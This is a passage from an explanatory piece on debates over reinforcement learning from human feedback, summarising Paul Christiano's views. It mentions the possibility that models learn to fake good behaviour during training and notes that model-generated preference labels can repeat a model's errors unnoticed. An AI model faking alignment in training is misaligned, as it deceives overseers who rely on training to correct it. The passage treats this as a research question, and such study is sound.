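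Others believe the whole approach will fail for very capable systems, so a first step along it is worth little. Christiano wrote that this would be a strong argument if true, but he thought most of the predicted failures would begin only after AI exceeded human ability by some unknown margin. He also considered it an open question whether models would learn to fake good behavior during training, and thought the existing arguments could justify a 50% probability that they would, but not 90%.

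He did not claim that all work on RLHF improves safety. He wanted researchers to focus on cases where a model seems to have information that its answers leave out, or where people can't easily judge whether an answer is right. He also mentioned in that discussion that developers might eventually use a model's own predictions of what people would prefer instead of collecting new human labels. The 2025 experiment that trained a reward model on labels from a pretrained Claude did roughly this. It made the method cheaper, but such labels can repeat the model's mistakes about what people want, and those mistakes are harder to find if people no longer check the labels.
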